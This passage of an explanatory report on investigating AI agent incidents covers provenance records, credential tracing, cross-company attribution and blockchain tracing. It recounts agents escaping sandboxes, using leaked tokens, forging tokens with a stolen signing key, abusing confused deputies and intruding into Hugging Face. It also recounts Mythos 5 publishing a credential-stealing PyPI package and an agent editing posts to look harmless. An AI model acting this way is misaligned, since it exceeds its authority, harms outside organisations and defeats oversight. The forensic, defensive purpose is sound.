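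These results are promising, but Cai and colleagues built the scenarios themselves, around the three routes that NeuroTaint looks for. Errors also accumulate when an investigator joins several findings. If each of four findings independently had a 92.1% chance of being right, all four would be right only about 72% of the time. A match in meaning is therefore better treated as a lead than as proof, particularly in the middle of a long chain.

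Stored notes are easier to trace if each one includes a record of its origin. *MemLineage* (2026) has the software sign every memory entry with a key belonging to whoever wrote it, such as the user, the agent or a tool. In the office example, the signature would show that an agent had written the entry containing the token. The investigator would still need the rest of the record to find the forum post.

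Even strong evidence that a source influenced an agent's action doesn't establish that the agent was entitled to follow that source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a contract to Alice and has a trusted directory entry, an old memory and an untrusted note in its context, any of which could influence the address it uses.

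### Recording provenance during the run

Investigators have less to infer if the software records the links as the agent works. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C vocabulary for this purpose. It adds AI agents as a type of agent, and tool executions and model calls as types of activity. The graph links each model call to the prompt and model it used, the response it generated, and the tool execution that relied on it. It also connects the call and the tool execution to the ordinary data and programs around them. A programmer adds a marker to each tool and a wrapper to the model, and the software then captures these records automatically.

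One example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers are developing an automated control system for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the printer builds it. A physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores each option. An AI agent then chooses one, taking its earlier decisions into account. If it chooses badly at layer 2, an engineer can trace the decision back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected.

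The system has had little testing so far. Souza and colleagues demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitated the printer's, while the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't measure how many links the system missed or apply it to a real incident. Much of the dependency explosion also remains. A print can have thousands of layers, and each decision feeds into the next, so the lineage of a late decision includes every earlier one. The graph shows which prompt was behind a decision, but not which sentence in the prompt mattered.

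Reasoning provenance is meant to fill this gap by recording the agent's own explanation. In Vispute and Kadam's design, each step has separate fields for why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. In their database example, the agent finds that one machine isn't accepting connections. It concludes that this explains the reported failures, drops its original plan and investigates that machine. The final diagnosis comes with a list of the supporting evidence.

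If run B had kept such a record, it might have contained the entry "the notes include a token for the supplier's server", and an investigator could have gone straight to the notes. The investigator would still need the exact match to confirm or contradict the explanation, because the agent writes the fields itself. Vispute and Kadam have only preliminary experience from one deployed agent that diagnoses faults, and they say that testing on other kinds of work is still under way.

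Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much structured links help in searching a log. Their recorder stores a hash of every document the agent retrieved and, when one agent delegates a task to another, a pointer to the event that started it. They planted a prompt injection (a text containing hidden instructions for the agent) in an artificial log. A plain text search for the safety check on a destructive action in the log returned 79 entries, of which one was right. A text search for who had delegated the action returned 13, again with one right. Queries on the structured fields returned only the right entry both times and also recovered the complete chain of events, which the text search could not do.

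That comparison favours the recorder because the same team designed the log, the incident and the questions, and used a simple text log as the alternative. Also, if run A had passed on a summary of the forum post, the stored hashes wouldn't link the summary to the post.

### AI help in reading provenance graphs

Even a well-built graph can be too large for a person to read. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that organisations that monitor their computers in this way generate hundreds of millions of records a day. It is a position paper that reports no experiment, and it argues that AI agents could interpret provenance graphs, identify the likely path of an attack and explain the evidence for it, which might make this kind of analysis a routine part of responding to incidents. It also warns that agents behave unpredictably and bring security weaknesses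 of their own, so people need to verify their output.

Souza and colleagues have built a modest version of this. Their system includes a chat window where a user can ask for the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. An agent translates the question into a search of the graph. They show one exchange and don't report how often the answers are right.

The OpenAI investigation provides better evidence from a real case, though for a narrower task. METR's analysis agents matched nearly all of the sampled messages to the tool calls that wrote them. A person can check each match by opening the call and comparing its text with the message. An investigator could likewise require an AI system that proposes a whole chain to cite a log entry for every edge and to mark the edges that rest only on similar meaning. In the office example, a reviewer could then confirm the token's path from the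 forum to the supplier's server by opening only a few entries.

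## Matching credentials and identities across organisations

The firm's log shows how run B obtained the supplier's access token, but not when the supplier created the token, who else has used it or whether it still works. To find these out, the investigator needs records from the supplier and from the forum where someone posted the token, and then has to work out which entries in those records refer to the same credential and the same agent.

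### The life of a credential

A credential passes through several stages, and each tends to leave a trace with a different organisation.

| Stage | What happens to the token | Trace | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | The supplier creates it for a customer | Entry with the token's identifier, owner, rights and expiry date | Supplier |
| Exposed | The customer pastes it into a forum post | The post, its edit history and archived copies | Forum, web archives |
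| Found | Run A reads the post | Tool output containing the token, and perhaps a page request | Firm, forum |
| Tested | A run checks whether it works | A small request, such as asking which account it belongs to | Firm, supplier |
| Shared | Run A copies it into the notes | The tool call and the changed file | Firm |
| Used | Run B downloads the price list | Request with the token's identifier, the time and a network address | Firm, supplier |
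| Exchanged | A run trades it for a token with wider rights | Entry for the new token, ideally with a link to the old one | Supplier |
| Revoked | The supplier cancels it | Time of cancellation, followed by refused requests | Supplier, and the firm if a run tries again |

A credential may skip some stages or repeat them. The issuer usually sees no sign of trouble until someone tests the token, so its log can make a theft look more recent than it was. Tests can also help to identify where the tokens were exposed. The OpenAI agent that found several users' Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset checked what the tokens could do before sharing them. If an issuer finds that someone tested unrelated customers' tokens within a few minutes, it should look for one place where all those tokens were exposed.

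Investigators can use the time a credential was revoked to compare two organisations' clocks. METR's team found that after Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, agents remarked that their credentials had stopped working, and one announced on the message board that a token was now invalid. The revocation must fall between the last successful request and the first failed one. If the issuer's log puts it outside that interval, one of the clocks is probably wrong.

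Investigators can most easily lose track of an agent when it exchanges a credential, because a search for the old one won't find the new one. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the service that renewed tokens for the company's package repository. They started with the shared credential for installing packages and obtained an administrator's token. An investigator needs the renewal service's log to connect the two.

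An agent can also make tokens itself if it steals the *signing key*, the secret that a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. OpenAI's agents stole the repository's key on 13 July. The service accepts tokens made this way but has no record of issuing them, so if the issuing log is complete, an accepted token that isn't in it suggests a stolen key. Cancelling forged tokens one by one doesn't stop anyone who has the key from making more. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository, and used it to make a new administrator token.

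### Services that act for someone else

Sometimes an agent uses a right without holding the credential for it. In ordinary *delegation*, the holder of a right chooses to let someone else exercise it, as when an office manager lets an assistant order paper. A good log records both the holder of the right and whoever exercised it.

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its rights on the outsider's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, which held both its statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

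OpenAI's agents found several such deputies:

- OpenAI's package repository could fetch files from the internet, which the agents could not do directly. They got it to fetch addresses of their choosing.
- Hugging Face's dataset servers could read their own settings, including credentials. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused a server to return these settings as if they were data.
- A public screenshot service would open any web page. Agents had it open a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the answer from the picture.

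In each case, the destination's log identifies the deputy that made the request. Hugging Face's record of the screenshot request would contain the screenshot company's network address, and an investigator would have to ask that company who had ordered the screenshot. For requests through the package repository, the next log to check would be OpenAI's, but it would show a credential that many runs shared, so the investigator would need the transcripts to identify the run.

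An investigator also needs to establish whether the agent took a credential or only induced its holder to use it. In the second case, the credential won't appear in the transcript, and replacing it won't stop the agent, because the fault is in the service. The dataset servers involved both. The agents had no right to read the settings and relied on the server's authority to read them, but the settings contained credentials that the agents could then use directly.

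### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's agents had left traces on Hugging Face weeks before the intrusion. The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to its package repository dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the repository, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May, more agents had found such notes and begun to add their own.

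Also on 13 May, an agent with permitted web access used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for the same protein file. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and a relay for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it happened in an unrelated research task. But an investigator who searched Hugging Face's logs only from July onwards would miss the first known occasions when OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face tokens.

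OpenAI had several chances to notice the pattern. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders traced the first security alert to a cybersecurity test but let the run continue. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent traffic made the repository unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands. They took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

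OpenAI put a rebuilt repository into service on 6 July, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the flaw behind the administrator token. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again by another route.

### The intrusion of 9 to 13 July

During the intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records that the other lacked. The table lists the main events in OpenAI's account beside the number of actions Hugging Face recovered for each day, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

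| Date | Main events in OpenAI's account | Actions Hugging Face recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents take control of an outside sandbox and find a leaked login for an account with a storage company | 3,779 |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posts them on the message board | 1,135 |
| 11 July | Agents extract production credentials from a dataset server, then run their own commands on it | 7,677 |
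| 12 July | Agents spread through several clusters and connect the outside sandbox to Hugging Face's private network | 3,892 |
| 13 July | Agents download source code | 1,130 |

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times here are in UTC). Its daily figures add up to 17,613 actions.

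The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a summary of the incident at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had used an outside sandbox set up by a Modal customer as their base for the whole campaign. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox while it was expelling them. It matched the logged actions to shell commands and compared them with its own records from the dataset servers and other parts of its platform.

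The agents had encrypted many of the instructions and files they sent, and Hugging Face used language models to decipher most of them. According to its original disclosure, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company, which is a good reason to have such a model ready before an incident.

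The recovered log accounts for much of what passed through the sandbox, but it covers only one of the agents' routes, and Hugging Face had only part of it. OpenAI had the transcripts and the message board, from which it could learn how an agent found a token and who received it. Hugging Face could determine what its servers had returned and which accounts the tokens belonged to.

The two published reconstructions are not fully independent, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's. Records from other companies are especially useful for this reason. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) had a monitoring system that identified two public repositories the agents used to pass files and automatically listed their contents and histories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items from these repositories. Willison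 points out that release notes from JFrog, which makes the package repository software, credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities. The notes support OpenAI's account that the software had unknown flaws, but not its account of what the agents did with them.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. Three more days passed before the companies realised that they were investigating the same events. OpenAI's report allows the steps to be put in order:

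1. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts associated with the package repository. Responders linked the activity to a cybersecurity test, and at 17:37 they began stopping the runs. Nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.
2. They learned that an earlier run had sent the repository's signing key to an outside site. A file held by the storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, led them to a single account that the agents had been using to store material.
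3. On 20 July, among files preserved from that account, they found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
4. Hugging Face answered that it had already *rotated* two of the credentials, meaning that it had replaced them and cancelled the old ones, while responding to its own incident.
5. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package repository and the same storage account had come up in its investigation.

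OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, and said so publicly on 21 July. A request to replace some passwords and keys had led to the connection. Neither company had recognised the other's intruder from its methods.

### How strong the matches were

The two rotated credentials do not by themselves show that the same intruder took them from both companies. Two companies won't hold the same long random token by coincidence, but if the token had been public, two unconnected people could have found it separately. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so a rotated credential was not necessarily a stolen one. The match would be much stronger evidence if Hugging Face's logs showed the intruder using that credential. OpenAI is suitably cautious in its report, saying only that the overlap made it possible that the companies were investigating the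 same incident.

The storage account's login was also public, in an archive of leaked text, so other people could have used it. But few intruders would choose that account out of all those available, and OpenAI's agents used it from 9 to 13 July, the same days as the intrusion.

The hostname was the most direct evidence of a link to OpenAI, because it belonged to a system that the company ran for its own research. The strength of that evidence depends on where Hugging Face found the name. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the name might have appeared in ordinary traffic. It would be much stronger evidence if it appeared in the intruder's own commands, although someone who knew the name could have planted it there to shift the blame.

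Investigators can combine such matches using *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable a match would be if the companies had the same intruder than if they had different ones. Suppose that before any match, the odds of a common intruder are 1 to 100, and that the ratios are 10 for the credentials, 20 for the storage account and 100 for the hostname. These numbers are invented. If the three matches are independent, the odds become

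(1/100) × 10 × 20 × 100 = 200,

or 200 to 1 in favour of a common intruder.

In this case the matches were not all independent. OpenAI had found the credentials inside the storage account, so any intruder who used the account could have found them too. If the matching credentials add no evidence beyond the matching account, the odds fall to (1/100) × 20 × 100 = 20 to 1. That would still justify stopping the tests and comparing records at once, but it is far from certain.

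The transcripts later proved that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion. They contain the agents' own commands and reasoning as they broke into Hugging Face, and METR's team read them without relying on any of the three matches. However, the agents may not have made every suspicious request. Strangers could also have used the user tokens while they were public, so Hugging Face would have to check each use against the transcripts before attributing it.

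### Attribution among many agents

Hugging Face's summary describes the intruder as "the agent", while METR's team counted about 700 participating agents. Many runs sent commands through one sandbox with the same stolen tokens, so they were hard to tell apart from outside. The shared package credential caused a similar problem in OpenAI's own repository.

Agents on the message board chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its exercise, and a later agent with the same exercise chose another name beginning with PHASEONE. Agents on another shared task posted as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Such a name can narrow the search to the runs on one task, but a shortened version may match several of those runs.

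METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that the name referred to an agent. By then the team had nearly all the relevant transcripts and could check the names against the runs. It found that a name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

The check relied on matching messages to the tool calls that wrote them, which is much better evidence of authorship than a similar style or a shared interest, because two runs of one model on the same task may well reason alike. Of the seven messages in the final sample that had no exact match, the team's analysis agents still traced six to a likely source. They had done far worse with an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, finding the author of only 3 out of 15 messages about the attack. A message without an author may simply come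 from a run whose transcript is missing. (How investigators judge whether they have found everything is a separate subject.)

METR's account, with names attached, shows how the agents divided the work. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 wanted a dataset that required its owner's approval, and asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. Early on 11 July, 38148c discovered how to make a dataset server return its own files. An agent called CURRENT repeated the method and posted it for the others. That afternoon, JAN183411 was the first to run commands on a Hugging Face server.

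OpenAI's report leaves out these names, but the times make it possible to join the two accounts.

| Event | METR's approximate time | OpenAI's time |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds the user tokens | 09:40 on 10 July | 09:41 |
| A server returns its own files | 04:40 on 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent runs commands on a server | 16:00 on 11 July | 16:07 |

The events and their order agree, so the unnamed agent that found the tokens in OpenAI's report is almost certainly 38148c.

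One run asked for the credentials, another found them, and many used them. In one instance, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a dataset server's credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. Hugging Face's log could show that someone had read ten rows with a valid credential, but only OpenAI's records could show which model had done it and that the run had received the credential from others. An investigator should therefore name the run responsible for each step in obtaining and using a credential, as far as the records allow.

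### Where the published accounts differ

The accounts agree on the general course of events but conflict on several details. One account, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Another, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives times from Hugging Face's report.

| Question | One account | Another account |
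|---|---|---|
| How many working user tokens did the agent find on 10 July? | OpenAI: 14 | METR: 2 |
| When did agents first run commands on the outside sandbox? | Dubach: 04:01 on 9 July, with administrator rights | OpenAI: 08:30, and with administrator rights at 11:34 |
| Did they need a key to use the sandbox? | OpenAI: its entry point required no authentication | Willison: it had a weak key |
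| When did agents start the July message board? | OpenAI: 16:01 on 8 July | METR: about 23:00 |
| What happened to the earlier board in July? | METR: OpenAI attested that the switch to a new repository erased it | OpenAI: staff preserved the old repository's storage |
| When did OpenAI first contact Hugging Face? | Willison: 16 July | OpenAI: 17 July |
| Which credentials had Hugging Face already cancelled by 20 July? | Willison: the ones OpenAI had found | OpenAI: two of them |

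The conflict over the number of tokens is the most puzzling, because both accounts describe the same agent's discovery at almost the same minute. METR's team may have counted the tokens the agent had tested by a certain point, or its analysis agents may have made a mistake. A count could also refer to tokens found, tokens that worked or separate user accounts. OpenAI is more specific, saying that the agent found 14 tokens and confirmed that the associated accounts had write permission. Hugging Face could settle the question by checking which users' tokens were tested that morning.

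Two of the other conflicts may come from different definitions. PHASEONE10841 found that it could create directories in the repository, and about seven hours later it used one to leave a message. OpenAI's start time for the board fits the first directory, while METR's fits the first message. The conflict over the older board's fate matters more, because METR's team saw almost nothing from before 6 July. If OpenAI's new repository started empty while the old one's storage survived elsewhere, both statements could be true, and investigators might still recover the missing messages. OpenAI's report dates several early posts, so some record of them exists.

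The times for the outside sandbox are harder to reconcile because they differ by seven and a half hours. Hugging Face's times come from logs it recovered from the sandbox. OpenAI's later time is for the first "confirmed" administrator access, so OpenAI may have missed an earlier run or required stronger evidence. A clock may also have been wrong. Comparing the times that both sides recorded for a second event would probably show whether the clocks explain the gap.

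OpenAI's account of the sandbox is also inconsistent. The narrative describes an entry point that needed no authentication, but the list of key events includes agents sharing a key for the application at 03:32 on 9 July. The application may have had several entry points, or it may have accepted the key without requiring it. The explanation affects whether an inventory should record a stolen credential, an unprotected service or both.

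OpenAI's written report is the better source for the dates of contact and the number of cancelled credentials. Willison worked from a short talk, and the report appeared nearly three weeks later.

### Comparing credentials without revealing them

Organisations that want to compare stolen credentials face a practical problem, because sending the list exposes every item on it that still works. They can compare *keyed fingerprints* instead, which are keyed hashes like those that logging software can store in place of a token. With a standard construction called HMAC, the fingerprint of a credential *t* under a secret key *K* is

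*f* = HMAC(*K*, *t*).

Nobody can work backwards from this value to a long random token. The comparison has four steps:

1. The organisations agree on a new key for this inquiry and on an exact format for the credentials, because an extra space would change the result.
2. Each computes the fingerprints of its own list.
3. Each sends the other a single digest of its whole list. This commits both sides, so neither can copy entries from the other's list and present them as its own.
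4. They exchange the fingerprints, check them against the digests and look for values that appear in both lists.

If OpenAI had fingerprinted the tokens from the storage account and Hugging Face had fingerprinted those it had rotated, the companies would have found the two matches without sending each other any tokens. An issuer can also compare the fingerprints it receives with those of all its current tokens and cancel any that match, including tokens it did not know had been taken.

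The key is particularly important for passwords that people choose. Suppose an attacker intercepts a list containing an ordinary hash of "Leeds4471". If they guess that the password is one of 1,000 towns followed by four digits, a computer can try all 10 million possibilities in seconds. With a keyed hash, the attacker can't test guesses without *K*, but the other organisation can because it has *K*. For weak passwords, a better choice is *private set intersection*, a family of protocols in which each side learns which items the lists share but can't test guesses against the rest afterwards. A dishonest participant can still add guesses to its own list before the comparison.

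Many services store only a hash of each token, *H*(*t*), so that a thief who copies their database gets no working credentials. Both organisations can then compare HMAC(*K*, *H*(*t*)), since the one that found the token can calculate the hash itself. This fails if the service combined each token with a different random value before hashing it, unless it shares those values.

A shared fingerprint shows that both organisations have a record of the same credential, but not how either record came about. The fingerprints of exchanged or forged tokens won't match if each side has seen a different token. Investigators then have to compare the identifier of the account or signing key behind the tokens. Many formats store this identifier in readable form inside the token.

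## Tracing money, accounts and computing power

An agent often uses a stolen credential to get something it can spend or use, such as money, goods, an account or processor time. The suppliers keep records of these things. Suppose the office firm has given its purchasing agent a payment card, and the next statement shows £180 paid to an electronics shop that nobody recognises. The statement doesn't list the goods or identify the run in which they were bought, so the investigator has to find other records that do.

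### Records for each kind of resource

| Resource | What the records show | Who has them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank or on a card | Amount, payee, time, refused attempts | Bank, card company, payee | Which run paid, and often what for |
| Cryptocurrency | Transfers between addresses | Anyone, for most currencies | Who controls the addresses |
| An account | Time of registration, email address or phone number, network address, later sign-ins | The service | Whether a person or an agent was using it |
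| Goods | Order, delivery address, tracking, proof of delivery | Shop, courier | Who decided to order them |
| Rented computers | Type of machine, hours, price, credential that started it | Cloud provider, customer | What the machine computed |
| The operator's own processors | Load, power use, running programs | Operator | Which tool call started the program |

The shop's order might show that the £180 bought a label printer for the firm's second branch. If the order number also appears in one run's transcript, the investigator has found the run. Matching by date alone is riskier, because a bank approves a card payment at once but may not enter it on the statement until days later. Statements also leave out refused payments, so the investigator should ask the bank for those separately.

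A registration record can identify the run that opened an account, but other runs may have used the account since, as happened in AISI's exercise, so the investigator needs the sign-in records too. AISI also reports that an agent in the exercise edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged its malicious contribution. Only the service's edit history would show what the agent had originally posted.

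A cloud bill shows extra rented machines, but it doesn't show every misuse. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 19 July agents stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment. Changing a setting may cost nothing, so an investigator would look for the change in the provider's log of administrative actions. The bill may also stay the same if an agent uses machines that its operator has already paid for.

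### Signed purchase authorisations

A card record shows that someone presented valid card details, but not that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is meant to provide evidence of consent through *mandates*, digitally signed statements that the parties to a payment can check later.

If the user is present, the merchant and then the user sign the contents and price of the basket before the agent pays. If the user will be away, they sign a statement beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy and within what limits. The bank and the card network receive a further mandate recording that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

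An office manager might sign a mandate for an agent to buy two boxes of printer paper for less than £40 by Friday. If the merchant's signed basket contained a label printer for £180, the investigator could compare the two documents and show that the purchase exceeded the mandate. A mandate for "office supplies" would help less, because it might cover a label printer. The signature can't show that the manager read the text before signing, and an agent that pays in some other way leaves no mandate.

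### Blockchain tracing

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record that doesn't include names. On Bitcoin, people receive money at *addresses*, which are strings of characters derived from cryptographic keys. A payment creates an *output*, an amount that only someone with the key to the receiving address can spend. When someone spends several outputs in one transaction, those outputs become the transaction's *inputs*, and each needs a signature made with the matching key.

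The main heuristic of blockchain tracing is that addresses spent from in the same transaction probably have the same owner. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another spends from B and C, then all three probably belong to the same owner. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues used this rule to group addresses into clusters. To find out who owned the clusters, they made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services, and noted which addresses the services used. An investigator who traces money to an exchange's cluster can then ask the exchange which customer received it.

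Meiklejohn and colleagues also tried to recognise *change* with a second rule. An output has to be spent whole, so someone who pays 3 coins from an output of 10 usually sends the remaining 7 to a new address of their own. An early version of the rule merged several large, unrelated businesses into one cluster, including the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road, because a single wrong link can join two clusters of any size.

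The rule about shared inputs fails in several situations:

- In a *CoinJoin*, several people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, so the rule treats strangers as one owner.
- An exchange may spend many customers' deposits together. The rule then correctly finds that the exchange controls the addresses, but not whose money it was.
- When one customer of an exchange pays another, the exchange may only update its private accounts, and the blockchain shows nothing.
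- On Ethereum, an ordinary payment comes from a single address, so there are no inputs to compare.

Even a correct cluster of addresses can't show which agent run signed a payment, or whether the operator did. Anyone with an address's key can sign, and an operator may have given the same key to thirty runs or kept a copy. An investigator can identify the signer if the tool call that made the payment also recorded the transaction's identifier, because the same identifier appears on the blockchain.

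### Mixed funds

Tracing becomes harder when authorised and unauthorised money are mixed in one wallet. Suppose an agent's wallet receives 60 units from its operator, then 40 units that the agent had no right to take, and the agent spends 50. Investigators have three common rules for deciding how much of the unauthorised money it spent.

| Rule | Tainted units among the 50 spent | Tainted units among the 50 left |
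|---|---|---|
| Poison: any mixture is wholly tainted | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional: each payment has the same mix as the wallet | 20 | 20 |
| First in, first out: the oldest money leaves first | 0 | 40 |

Part of the answer doesn't depend on any rule. If a wallet received *A* authorised and *U* unauthorised units and paid out *S*, the unauthorised part of the payment lies between

max(0, *S* − *A*) and min(*S*, *U*).

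Here the limits are 0 and 40. If the agent had spent 75 units, at least 15 would have been unauthorised under any rule, because only 60 were authorised.

The poison rule gives 50, which is above the upper limit, and it taints 100 units in total when only 40 were taken. It is therefore useless for measuring a loss, but it suits an exchange or investigator who wants a list of every payment that might contain unauthorised money. After a few transfers, that list may include payments involving many people who had nothing to do with the agent.

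The proportional rule, also called the haircut rule, keeps the total at 40. It suits cases where several victims have claims on the same pool and none has priority. But it dilutes the taint with each mixing. If the 50 units, which are 40% tainted, pass through ten more wallets and each mixes them with an equal amount of clean money, the final mixture is about 0.04% tainted, which is too diluted to be of much use as a finding.

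First in, first out also keeps the total at 40, but it traces particular units instead of spreading the taint. An English court applied it to a bank account in 1816, in Clayton's Case. It suits recovering specific sums because it identifies particular payments. But the result depends on the order of arrival, so anyone who knows which rule investigators use can arrange the order to suit themselves. If the unauthorised 40 had arrived first, the rule would count all 40 as spent.

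Bitcoin sometimes avoids the problem. The wallet would hold one output of 60 and another of 40, and the public record would show which one the agent used. If it spent the 60 and received 10 as change, the unauthorised 40 never moved. Investigators need the rules when a transaction uses both outputs, or when money sits in a single balance, as it does in a bank account or on Ethereum.

An investigator should choose the rule that suits the purpose of the inquiry and state it in the report, since the records can't establish any one of these answers as true. None of the rules determines whether the agent was allowed to make the payment, because buying a label printer could exceed the agent's instructions even if every unit came from the operator.

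### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company and retrieve a flag. In the exercise, it found setup instructions that told the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. If Mythos 5 published a package under that name on PyPI, the fictional company's systems might install it and run its code. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. (Mythos 5 mostly described PyPI as part of the simulation, which matters for judging its intentions but doesn't change the steps.)

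Working backwards from the package gives a chain of requirements:

1. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account.
2. To open the account, it needed an email address.
3. To get an email address, it needed a phone number.
4. To get a phone number, it needed money, because it had failed to find a free phone service.

The agent tried to get money by using credentials for online payment processors, looking for cryptocurrency, and entering a well-known test card number on a Stripe checkout page that it took to be simulated. All of these attempts failed. It then went back to the second requirement and found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI hadn't blocked, so it no longer needed the phone number or the money.

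Anthropic numbers the run's actions from 0 to 1881, so the chain can also be read in the order in which it happened.

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials found in the exercise | Internet access |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish the package | Nothing yet |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers | No way into PyPI |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money | Neither |
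| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed | Its code ran on 15 outside systems |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them | Access to a security company's database |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on another malicious package | Nothing, because the session timed out |

This timeline highlights no actions between 560 and 1395, so readers have to check the full transcript Anthropic published to learn when Mythos 5 found the free email service.

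The failed search for an email account, a phone number and money took about 475 actions, a quarter of the run. It explains why the PyPI account had a disposable address, and it identifies other organisations to contact. A payment processor may have a record of a refused sign-in or a declined card, and an email provider may still have a half-finished registration. The owner of the credentials that Mythos 5 tried may need to replace them. Because every attempt to get money failed, the investigator doesn't have to look for a payment behind the account.

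At about action 870, the software summarised the earlier part of the run. Someone who read only what came after that point would find the package, the account and the disposable address, but not the search for money that came before them.

### From the package to the leaked credential

Mythos 5 published three versions of the package. Anthropic reported in July that 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's malware scanner. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. This lowers the likely harm, because an isolated scanner should contain nothing worth stealing.

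One scanner contained its vendor's credentials. When it installed the package, the hidden code sent them to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database. Mythos 5 hadn't chosen this company and had no information about it when uploading the package. Its access therefore depended on an outside company's decision to install the package, which nobody could have predicted from the transcript up to that point.

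Several organisations should have records of this last part. PyPI can supply the time of each upload and the account behind it, the vendor can examine what its scanner ran, and the database's log should contain a sign-in soon after the credentials reached the collection point. If the times agree, the investigator can link these events without relying on the agent's transcript alone.

PyPI's reports on other attacks show how precise its records can be. After attackers took over a maintainer's account through a phishing email, PyPI (2025) reported that they had created two access tokens and uploaded two releases. PyPI (2026) reported that the malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular package, was first reported 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and that the total exposure was 2 hours 32 minutes.

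Such records could settle how long Mythos 5's package was available. In July, Anthropic said roughly an hour. In September, it said about 90 minutes, then corrected this on 10 September to less than an hour. The length matters because people could have installed the package from PyPI only during that time. Download counts would not give the number of victims, though, because a package can be downloaded without being run.

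Anthropic didn't name the package, and outsiders have tried to identify it without these records. Corgea, a security company, points to anthropickit, a malicious upload that package-tracking services had catalogued weeks before the disclosure. Another company, Aikido, had independently picked the same one. Corgea calls the match highly plausible but unconfirmed. The tracking services say the code stole keys and other secrets during installation. That fits Anthropic's account, but it would also fit many other malicious packages. An upload time that matched the transcript would be much better evidence.

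The vendor's identity is also unpublished. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic Incident* that the description fitted his company, StepSecurity, and many of its competitors. Nobody had notified StepSecurity, but it didn't want to rely on that, so it asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not one of the affected organisations. Other vendors whose scanners ran the package could find out for themselves whether they were affected if they had kept records of their scanners' connections.

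### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

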